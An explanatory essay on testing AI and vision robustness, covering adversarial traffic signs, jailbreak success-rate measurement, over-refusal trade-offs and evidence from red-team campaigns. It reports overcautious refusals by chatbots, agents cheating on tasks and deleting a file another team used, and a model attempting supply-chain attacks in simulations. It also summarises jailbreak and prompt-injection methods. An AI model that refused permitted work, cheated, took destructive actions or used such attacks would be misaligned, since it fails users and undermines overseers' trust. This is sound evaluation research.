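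### Attackers have budgets and habits

One objection is that attackers are predictable too. They have limited money and time, and many reuse familiar methods. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target and run a greater risk of detection with each further attempt. An email provider can predict much of tomorrow's spam from today's. On this view, attackers differ only in degree from ordinary users, whose behaviour also changes over time.

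The objection is right about budgets and short periods, but attackers keep a habit only while it works. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, whereas 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model used a graphical interface. Someone who usually attacks coding agents would have good reason to switch to agents that use graphical interfaces. Forecasts based on typical attackers also miss the rare expert whose discovery the others will copy.

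Testers can make partial use of this predictability by putting a prior on attackers' resources instead of on their inputs. If a share $\pi_k$ of attackers has budget $B_k$, an estimate of the success rate is

$$\sum_k \pi_k \max_{a \,:\, c(a) \le B_k} P(\text{success} \mid a),$$

where $a$ is a plan of attack and $c(a)$ its cost. Records of past attacks can help to estimate the shares, while the maximum allows attackers to choose any plan they can afford. The estimate is still too high if attackers fail to find the best plan, and too low if one of them shares a method that makes it cheaper for everyone else.

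### Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

An attacker may have only one chance to place an altered road sign, and usually can't see how the car's software classifies it. Even so, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded in *DARTS* (2018), in which researchers drove past altered signs while their own recognition software analysed the video. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that such signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions.

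Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general. They reproduced three attacks meant to hide a sign from the software, developed each against two publicly available recognition models, and tried the results on four recent cars from popular brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. In the original papers, attacks developed on one academic model and used on another had an average success rate of 51.6%. On the commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed every time, and the overall success rate was 6.67%.

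The other two combinations, both with a stop sign and the same car, succeeded in all three runs. In the original papers, these two attacks had worked less than half the time on unfamiliar models. An attacker who can't test a car might therefore expect a success rate near the 6.67% average. But someone who owned the vulnerable car model could have tried all six versions of the stop-sign attack, found the two that worked, and used them against other cars of the same model.

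The team suggests that the cars' memory explains part of the low success rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If $q_i$ is the chance that the attack works at moment $i$, and the moments are independent, then

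$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i).$$

An attack that hides a sign from the car 90% of the time at each moment hides it for all ten moments only 35% of the time. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once in ten moments 65% of the time. The success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to at most 6.6% when measured in a way that takes memory into account, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

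But memory of signs can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The attacks may also have failed because the cars' recognition models differ from those the attackers practiced on.

For safety, the team drove at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so the results may not hold for normal traffic. The team ran each combination only three times, and three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The low overall rate is more reliable than the result for any one combination.

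An attacker can also choose favourable conditions. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack on traffic signs that uses fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp. The researchers filmed the signs from a Tesla on a closed road, but analysed the video with academic models on a separate computer. With one of these models, the attack hid the sign in 91.6% of cases at 200 lux, roughly the light in a dim room, but in only 31.5% at 3,000 lux. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran their own tests in sunlight of at least 25,000 lux. Testers who averaged the success rate over a typical day would underestimate the risk from an attacker who waits until dusk.

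## Whether robustness to chance and robustness to attack go together

Developers would like robustness to chance and robustness to attack to go together, so that a car's sign detector trained to cope with sensor noise also resists altered signs, and a chatbot hardened against jailbreaks is also safer for ordinary users, such as a worried parent. For image classifiers, a theorem connects errors in random noise with errors an attacker could exploit. For language models there are only experiments, and some results conflict.

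### How close the nearest error is

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and add random noise. Every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, receives an independent error from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $E$ for the set of images the classifier gets wrong, and $d(\mathbf{x}, E)$ for the distance from a noisy image $\mathbf{x}$ to the nearest of them (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If the classifier errs on at least a share $\mu$ of the noisy images, with $\mu$ below one half, then

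$$\operatorname{median}\; d(\mathbf{x}, E) \;\le\; -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and holds for any classifier, however it works.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about −2.33, so at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so the noise typically has a length of $\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 39$, about 170 times the 0.23 distance. Shifting about 3,500 of the image's values by one step on the usual 256-level scale produces a change of length 0.23.

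The gap is so large because random noise spreads over all 150,528 directions, so it typically moves the image by only about 0.1 along any one of them. If the errors begin behind a flat boundary 0.23 away, random noise crosses it 1% of the time, while an attacker who knows the direction can move the image straight across. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender because, by the inequality, no other arrangement of errors with the same total probability puts the median noisy image farther from an error.

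Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the bound, to about 0.48, and cutting it to one in a billion raises the bound to 0.60. For half of the noisy images to be at least 1.0 away from any error, the error rate in noise would have to be below about $10^{-23}$. A natural failure rate low enough to meet almost any safety target can therefore leave errors within an attacker's reach.

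### What the theorem assumes

The bound requires independent normal noise and this measure of distance. Ford and colleagues also assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label. The theorem guarantees only that an error exists near an already noisy image, not that an attacker can find it or print it on a road sign.

In experiments on clean photographs, Ford and colleagues used a standard search method on several classifiers and found errors at roughly the distance expected if the boundary were flat. In one example, a classifier mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The typical noise had a length of 31.4. Using the search, they found an image labeled "miniature poodle" only 0.19 from the clean photograph, and one with a different wrong label at a distance of 0.024.

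Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a problem in which the attacker could use only natural inputs. A neural network had to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other in 500 dimensions, a point was on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. A search restricted to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

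The team proved a similar bound for this problem, so a small but nonzero error rate again implies nearby errors. A simpler network with enough training data reached a perfect solution, with no errors at all. With less data, the same type of network had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$, which random testing could never have distinguished from zero, but it still had errors that an attacker could find.

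Such theorems don't carry over directly to text. A message is a sequence of separate tokens, so nobody can add a little normally distributed noise to it, and inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer. Engineers could add noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside a model, and the inequality would hold there. But the nearest error might not correspond to any text, so an attacker who can only type could never send it.

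### Noise, blur and fog

Ford and colleagues also tested whether training against attacks helps with natural damage to images. In adversarial training, a program searches for small changes that cause errors, and the classifier trains on the altered images. They compared this with training on random noise by testing the classifiers on 15 types of image damage at five levels of severity.

On small photographs, adversarial training and training on noise both improved average accuracy across the benchmark. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and training on noise helped more with noise. Both made the classifier worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained classifier was right 55% of the time, compared with 86% for one with ordinary training. Engineers who hardened a car's camera software in this way would therefore have to test it again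 in fog, because its accuracy there could fall even if its average accuracy improved.

The connection with random noise was stronger. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken also failed to improve accuracy in noise. One exception was a classifier of handwritten digits that had become more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise. A poor result in noise is therefore a good reason to doubt a defence, but not proof that it fails. Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences in noise partly because this is much easier than searching thoroughly for attacks.

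### Searching like an attacker among natural inputs

An attacker who alters pixels can produce images that no camera would record. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, also searched for the worst case, but only among situations that could arise naturally. They tested agents trained to drive a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, which failed if the car hit a wall, and agents trained to keep a simulated human body standing, which failed if the body fell.

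A finished agent fails too rarely for a program to learn much from its failures. The team therefore taught a neural network which starting conditions were dangerous using records from training, when earlier versions of the agent failed more often. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

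| Task | Random runs until a failure | Runs with the search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Staying upright | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents per task. Training a standing agent took fewer than 300,000 runs, and that many random tests would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no fall. Importance sampling also let the team turn the results into unbiased estimates of the natural failure rate. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 14 times fewer runs than random testing for driving and 34 times fewer for standing.

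The search also helped to choose a more reliable agent. The team compared 50 versions of the standing agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the team could not rank those 36 by their results. Using estimates based on the search, the team chose a version that fell less than a third as often. Here an adversarial method improved robustness to chance because the starting conditions came from the natural distribution and the team corrected for how it had selected them.

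Repairing known failures was less dependable. The team restarted agents from the conditions that had made them fail during training. One agent trained to stand then passed all of them but still fell from other starting positions. The method of Uesato and colleagues could miss failures for a related reason, since it relies on a finished agent failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors.

### Training a text filter against human attackers

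Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured the two kinds of robustness separately in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character came to harm. The classifier failed when it let an injury through.

The team trained a first classifier on story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote failures by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those failures. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier, replacing some ordinary examples with an equal number of new failures so that the amount of training data stayed the same.

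| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless excerpts blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After the training, attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, but measured reliability on ordinary stories didn't change. The training may still have had an effect there. Two misses in 2,447 injuries are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a halving or doubling could easily have gone undetected. The team had to label 100,033 excerpts to find those 2,447 injuries, and measuring a smaller difference would take many more.

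The failures that contractors found in the final classifier tended to be milder than those in the first. The worst in a small sample only implied that a character's father had died, whereas the first classifier had passed a line implying that someone had lost a hand. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, using other strategies, they found failures that described injuries more directly. The doubled times therefore apply to these contractors and may not hold for attackers who try different strategies.

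Blocking a quarter of harmless excerpts had little effect on story quality here because the story generator could write another sentence. Human raters judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user does not automatically get another answer.

### Natural questions close to refused ones

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse examples of harmful requests. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the refusals extend to ordinary-sounding questions with a similar meaning. The study began with 100 harmful requests from a public test set. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all of them when it always chose the most likely next token.

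For each request, a model without safety training wrote harmful answers, and GPT-4o then wrote about 1,000 questions that would lead to those answers. The team compared these questions with 1,000 direct paraphrases. Neither model was told to get past a safeguard, and neither adjusted what it wrote in response to the tested model's replies.

| Tested model and questions | Requests with at least one success in 1,000 | Requests with at least 100 | Average share of questions that succeeded |
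|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions written from answers | 89% | 8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrases | 67% | 6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5, questions written from answers | 99% | 53% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrases | 92% | 69% | 26.4% |

GPT-4o gives a harmful reply to an average of 3.6% of the questions written from answers, so its refusals extend to most of them. But someone who can send a thousand such questions will succeed on 89 of the 100 topics. Addepalli (2025), in *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, summarises the result as safety training that generalises, but not completely.

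GPT-3.5 complied with 29% of the original requests. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that newer models had trained on these requests or similar ones. Paraphrases succeed about twelve times less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, but questions written from answers succeed only about three times less often. One would expect this pattern if training helps most with wordings close to the training examples. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

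The 89% figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, a smaller OpenAI model. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies would report about ten successes per thousand questions even for a model that never failed. Although the questions sound natural, they concern harmful subjects, so the 3.6% is not a failure rate for ordinary users. For example, either a bully or a teacher preparing a lesson on bullying might ask how people use social media to ridicule someone's body.

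The clearest evidence that a model can have one kind of robustness without the other comes from tests of three defences on GPT-3.5. One removes words that aren't in a dictionary, another substitutes synonyms, and the third adds random changes to the prompt. They cut the success rate of a leading optimised attack from 93% to between 4% and 11%, but the natural questions still succeeded on 82% to 88% of topics, down from 95%. The defences rely on optimised prompts being strange and fragile, which ordinary questions are not. Nobody had adapted the optimised attack to the defences, so its low success rate may overstate how well they protect against such attacks.

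### When hardening makes a model refuse harmless requests

A shop owner has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot which shoplifting tricks to watch for, but a thief might ask a similar question. If a developer makes the chatbot more resistant to misuse by thieves and it then refuses the owner, the change has created a new failure for ordinary users.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless prompts that look suspicious. They had a language model create the harmless prompts by rewriting harmful ones, and three other models checked the results. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates rank the models identically. Most of the jailbreak defences they added to two of the models also increased refusals of harmless prompts.

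The trade-off varied by model. A system prompt telling models to be helpful and safe raised GPT-3.5's refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. Several leading models had already refused each of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts, which were selected to be hard, so the refusal rates on them are far higher than users would normally encounter.

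Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a different result with 21 open-weight models. The correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers was practically zero (−0.032), whereas a strict trade-off would have made it strongly negative. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, but that range still excludes a trade-off as strong as the one Cui and colleagues found.

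| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the idea of a trade-off between the two measures, but Qwen does well on both and Airavata does badly on both. Refusals also affected some users more than others. In another set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless ones that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor once refused to respond to a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish.

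The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Cui and colleagues measure how often a model refuses a harmful prompt, while Al Hasan and Biswas measure how often it gives an unsafe answer, so a model that responds to a harmful prompt with safe advice counts as safe in the second study even though it didn't refuse. The two judge models in that study also disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe. Both studies mostly used fixed prompts, not adaptive attacks.

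Models can also differ in two separate ways. Suppose, for example, that a filter gives every request a suspicion score. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones.

| Filter | Refuses scores above | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Original, stricter | 1 | 98% | 16% |
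| Better filter (harmful requests average 5) | 2.5 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

A stricter threshold makes a filter block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, while a filter that better distinguishes the two makes fewer errors of both kinds. If a group of models differs mainly in strictness, a study will find a strong trade-off between the two errors. If the models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful from harmless requests, the correlation between the two error rates can disappear.

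### Hardening with fewer refusals

Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are an example of a better filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that evaluates each answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless on their own. A first check that takes little compute reads the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

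The new system would have refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, during which it only recorded its decisions. Anthropic reported 0.38% for its earlier system in 2025, although a later implementation of that design refused only 0.073%. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old design. One weakness is too few for a precise comparison, since attackers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one at the old rate. But refusals did not increase, so there is no sign that the company achieved robustness by making the filter stricter.

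Training can also reduce false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that leaving the refusal statement out of the responses used for safety training made models more willing to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. The models remained comparably safe on four fixed sets of jailbreak-style prompts.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If security researchers send one message in 1,000 and a filter refuses half of theirs, those refusals add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. In June 2026, cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reported complaints from such researchers about Claude Fable, whose safeguards also cover cybersecurity. They said it had blocked code reviews and even a request to read a blog post. One of them, Matt Suiche, thought the safeguards reacted to keywords, but he also preferred that Anthropic start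 with strict safeguards it could relax later, rather than loose ones that allowed misuse. These are individual reports and don't include a measured refusal rate.

Anthropic lets security professionals apply for access with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI has a similar programme. If verification works, attackers make up a smaller share of verified users than of all users, so the same question about a software weakness is less likely to be an attack when a verified user asks it. The developer can then answer it for verified users without loosening the filter for everyone else.

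## What a found failure is evidence of

Suppose a search agent asks a chatbot about a child's high blood glucose without mentioning the last insulin dose, and the chatbot recommends giving more insulin immediately. The agent reports this single failure, and the engineers need to know how serious it is. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes users who ask for something harmful from users who want harmless help with a subject in which mistakes are dangerous, such as drug dosing. The insulin message looks like a request for harmless help, although an attacker could send it too.

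### One dangerous dose, read three ways

If the search agent stands in for parents, the message is one point in a failure region $F$, the set of all messages that can draw the same dangerous advice. The importance of the finding then depends on the expected harm from the whole region:

$$H = \sum_{x \in F} p(x)\, e(x)\, \ell(x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often people send message $x$, $e(x)$ is the chance of a dangerous reply, and $\ell(x)$ is the average harm such a reply causes. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a child's high glucose and leaves out the last dose, and the chatbot answers a third of these dangerously. That makes about 33 dangerous replies per million conversations. If one in 30 of them leads to an emergency, the chatbot causes about one emergency per million conversations. The engineers can't work out any of these numbers from the message they found.

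How the testers found the message also matters. If it was the only failure in a random sample of 10,000 real conversations, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the failure rate between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800, which is a wide range but still an estimate. If a search agent found the message by rewriting its questions until one caused a failure, the testers can't estimate that rate, because the number of attempts mostly reflects how good the agent is at searching.

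Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, 622 of which involve destructive actions. The reports are unverified, but where they are accurate, people ran into these failures without any search agent. The collection can't provide a failure rate because nobody counted the tasks that went well. The share of incidents rated severe, 3.4%, also depends on which incidents people choose to post about.

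If the search agent stands in for an attacker, it no longer matters how often parents send the message. The finding shows that an exploitable weakness exists. Its importance depends on what resources the attack takes, how reliably it can be repeated, and what the attacker gains compared with other means. Someone who wants to know how much insulin is dangerous can consult a medical reference book, so the chatbot adds little. But an attacker who planted text in a web page that a medical assistant reads could make it give the same bad advice to thousands of parents, which a reference book would not let them do.

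Testers often don't say what kind of user their agent is meant to imitate. Suppose a report states only that an automated red team obtained dangerous dosing advice in 30% of its attempts. That figure isn't the failure rate for parents who ask the chatbot about doses, because the red team kept the wordings that worked. It also isn't an attacker's success rate if the agent had to sound like a parent or give up after five tries. The chatbot did fail, and engineers can still investigate, but they can't tell how urgent the problem is.

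Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones in six early red-teaming exercises, mostly by AI companies. Some evaluators with little time kept probing the same type of risk because it easily produced harmful replies, so the failures they collected partly reflect what was quick to find. There was no standard for what to publish, and only half of the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for future exercises to answer, including whether the testers' resources realistically match those of the adversary.

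| Source of the input | What the failure shows | What else engineers must know | Repair that fits | What finding nothing shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or ordinary use | The failure region contains at least this input | How often such inputs occur, how often they fail and how much harm follows | Fix the causes that do the most expected harm | An upper limit on the failure rate, if the inputs were a random sample of real use |
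| Attack | Someone can exploit the weakness | Cost, repeatability and gain over other means | Remove the weakness, or make attacks cost more than they are worth | That this search failed with this budget, which is informative only if it usually breaks weak systems |
| Unstated mixture | The system can fail | Whom the search represented and how it chose its inputs | Test again with a stated source before setting priorities | Very little |

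### What an attack success rate estimates

Testers who find many failures usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this rate to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which matters mainly as an estimate for patients outside the trial. An attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying probability, and testers have to define that probability before they can compare it with another. They need to specify what counts as an undesirable reply, the distribution of goals that attackers pursue, and conditions such as the attacker's access to the system and available resources.

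Testers also have to decide how to combine repeated attempts at one goal $g$. If $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ are the replies that an attack obtains under conditions $\mathcal{C}$, and the goal counts as achieved when at least one reply succeeds, the probability is

$$\alpha_k = P_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big(\max_{i \le k}\; s(y_i; g) = 1\Big).$$

With $k = 1$, this is the chance that a single reply succeeds. A larger $k$ gives a higher rate even if the attack is no better.

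Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which changes only the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, had a success rate of 0.89. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, had a success rate of 0.31. But Generation Exploitation got 392 replies per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while GCG got only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. A fairer comparison would also let GCG try 392 of the strings it produced during its search.

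The team repeated part of the experiment to measure the effect of the settings themselves. The success rate of a single reply stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it also gave a small chance to some requests that had almost none. These changes hardly affect the average for a single reply, but a request with a small chance on each try is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

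Elaborate attacks can also look better than they are because they get more tries. In another published study, 17 jailbreak methods got about 50 tries per request, while the unaltered requests got one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random, and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent advantage may come from the extra tries.

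Mistakes by the judge can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. If $\text{TPR}$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $\text{FPR}$ the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

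The test requests can also be wrongly labelled as harmful. In the study of 17 methods, the 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of them and clearly would not for two. A chatbot that answers a harmless request has helped an ordinary user, but the study counted the answer as a successful attack.

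Test conditions also matter outside jailbreaking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted such attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers simulated every action and switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so that they could measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The result is a good reason to investigate the model's behaviour, but the rate of completed attacks in the released product would also depend on how often the classifiers block them.

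### Cheating rates on a public tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. Each agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company's researchers wrote and keep private. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the ranking, in which the highest rate is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

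The scenarios are useful for comparing models because every model faces the same ones. They aren't a random sample of the work people give agents, so the rates don't show how often users will encounter cheating. Even the ranking could change with the mix of tasks. Suppose model A cheats in only two of the 25 scenarios, half the time in each, and model B cheats in only ten others, 20% of the time in each. The tracker would show 4% for A and 8% for B. If half of a customer's tasks resembled the two scenarios in which A cheats, A would cheat on 25% of that customer's tasks and B on at most 10%.

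Small differences may also be due to chance. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between that model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with rates of a few percent is much less certain. The order also depends on the threat. Google's newest models were among the strongest against instructions planted in web pages and other material. A company whose agents read many outside documents might therefore choose a different model from one whose agents work only on internal files. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

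The tracker also includes a case in which the same attacks produced two very different success rates. In a red-teaming competition in November, 2.8% of the participants' messages broke a model's safeguards, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The second rate is per participant, and a typical participant could send more than a thousand messages.

Published cheating rates in cybersecurity tests differ even more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks for the security company Dreadnode and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. He contrasts this with an audit by the US standards agency that found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The denominators differ, because his rate counts only passes and the agency's logs can include failed attempts. In Kouremetis's data, models passed 41.5% of the time on average and did so honestly 26.1%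 of the time, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs. That is still about 50 times the agency's figure, so the denominator explains only a small part of the gap.

Differences in how hard the auditors look and what they count probably explain some of the rest. NIST, the agency in question, warns that its figures show what its current tool detects and aren't absolute claims about any model. AISI counts an agent as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It calls its results lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Gray Swan also tests everyday office and software tasks, where the rules are often implicit. The same model could therefore get a different cheating rate from each auditor.

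### How much a clean result says

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one test result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model: in the worse one, a share $p_u$ of prompts leads to harm, and in the better one a smaller share $p_s$. If all $n$ prompts in a test turn out clean, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{P(\text{no harm} \mid \text{worse})}{P(\text{no harm} \mid \text{better})} = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

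Testers update their belief by multiplying the odds that the model is the worse one by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful replies with probability $0.999^{520} \approx 59.4\%$, and a model with a rate of 0.05% would give none with probability $0.9995^{520} \approx 77.1\%$. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77, as Kaur reports. After seeing no harmful replies, someone who began with even odds on which model was being tested would lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%. One harmful reply among the 520 would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise the probability from 50% to 61%.

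The same test is much more informative when harm is common. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for a clean result is 0.073, which lowers the probability that the tested model is the worse one from 50% to about 7%. Kaur emphasises that a clean result is then stronger evidence than a single failure, but both results favour the better model. The worse model would produce about five harmful replies and the better one between two and three, so the ratio for finding only one is 0.15. With 520 prompts and a better model that has half the harm rate of the worse one, a single failure counts against the tested model only if the worse rate is below about 0.27%.

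| Worse harm rate (better rate is half) | Clean prompts for a tenfold change in the odds | For a hundredfold change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How much the odds must change before testers release a model depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, testers should require a hundredfold change in the odds before release. The largest of the eight public test sets in the paper has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for harm rates of 1% but far too few for 0.1%.

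These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, and test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. In groups of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Testers also need to count harmful responses, not just the prompts that produced them, because users receive individual responses. Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts drew a response that counted as harmful. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

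### When a failed attack proves nothing

Kaur extends the calculation to searches that adapt as they go. Write $q_1$ for the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ for the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. In the earlier example, with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the campaign instead breaks 90% of both unsafe and safe models, the ratio is 1, and a failed campaign provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

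The difference between the two success rates matters more than a high success rate. When the rates are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and five independent failures in a row provide slightly less evidence than one failure when the rates are 90% and 10%. A caption in the paper puts the difference in evidence between these two cases at two orders of magnitude, but the paper's own figures give a factor of about five per campaign. A campaign counts as one trial however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

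An attack that breaks every model can't help a customer choose between two of them, but it can still be a serious problem because an attacker can use it against either one. "Safe" in this calculation means that the model's risk is acceptable, and a model can meet that standard and still have weaknesses that a skilled search will find.

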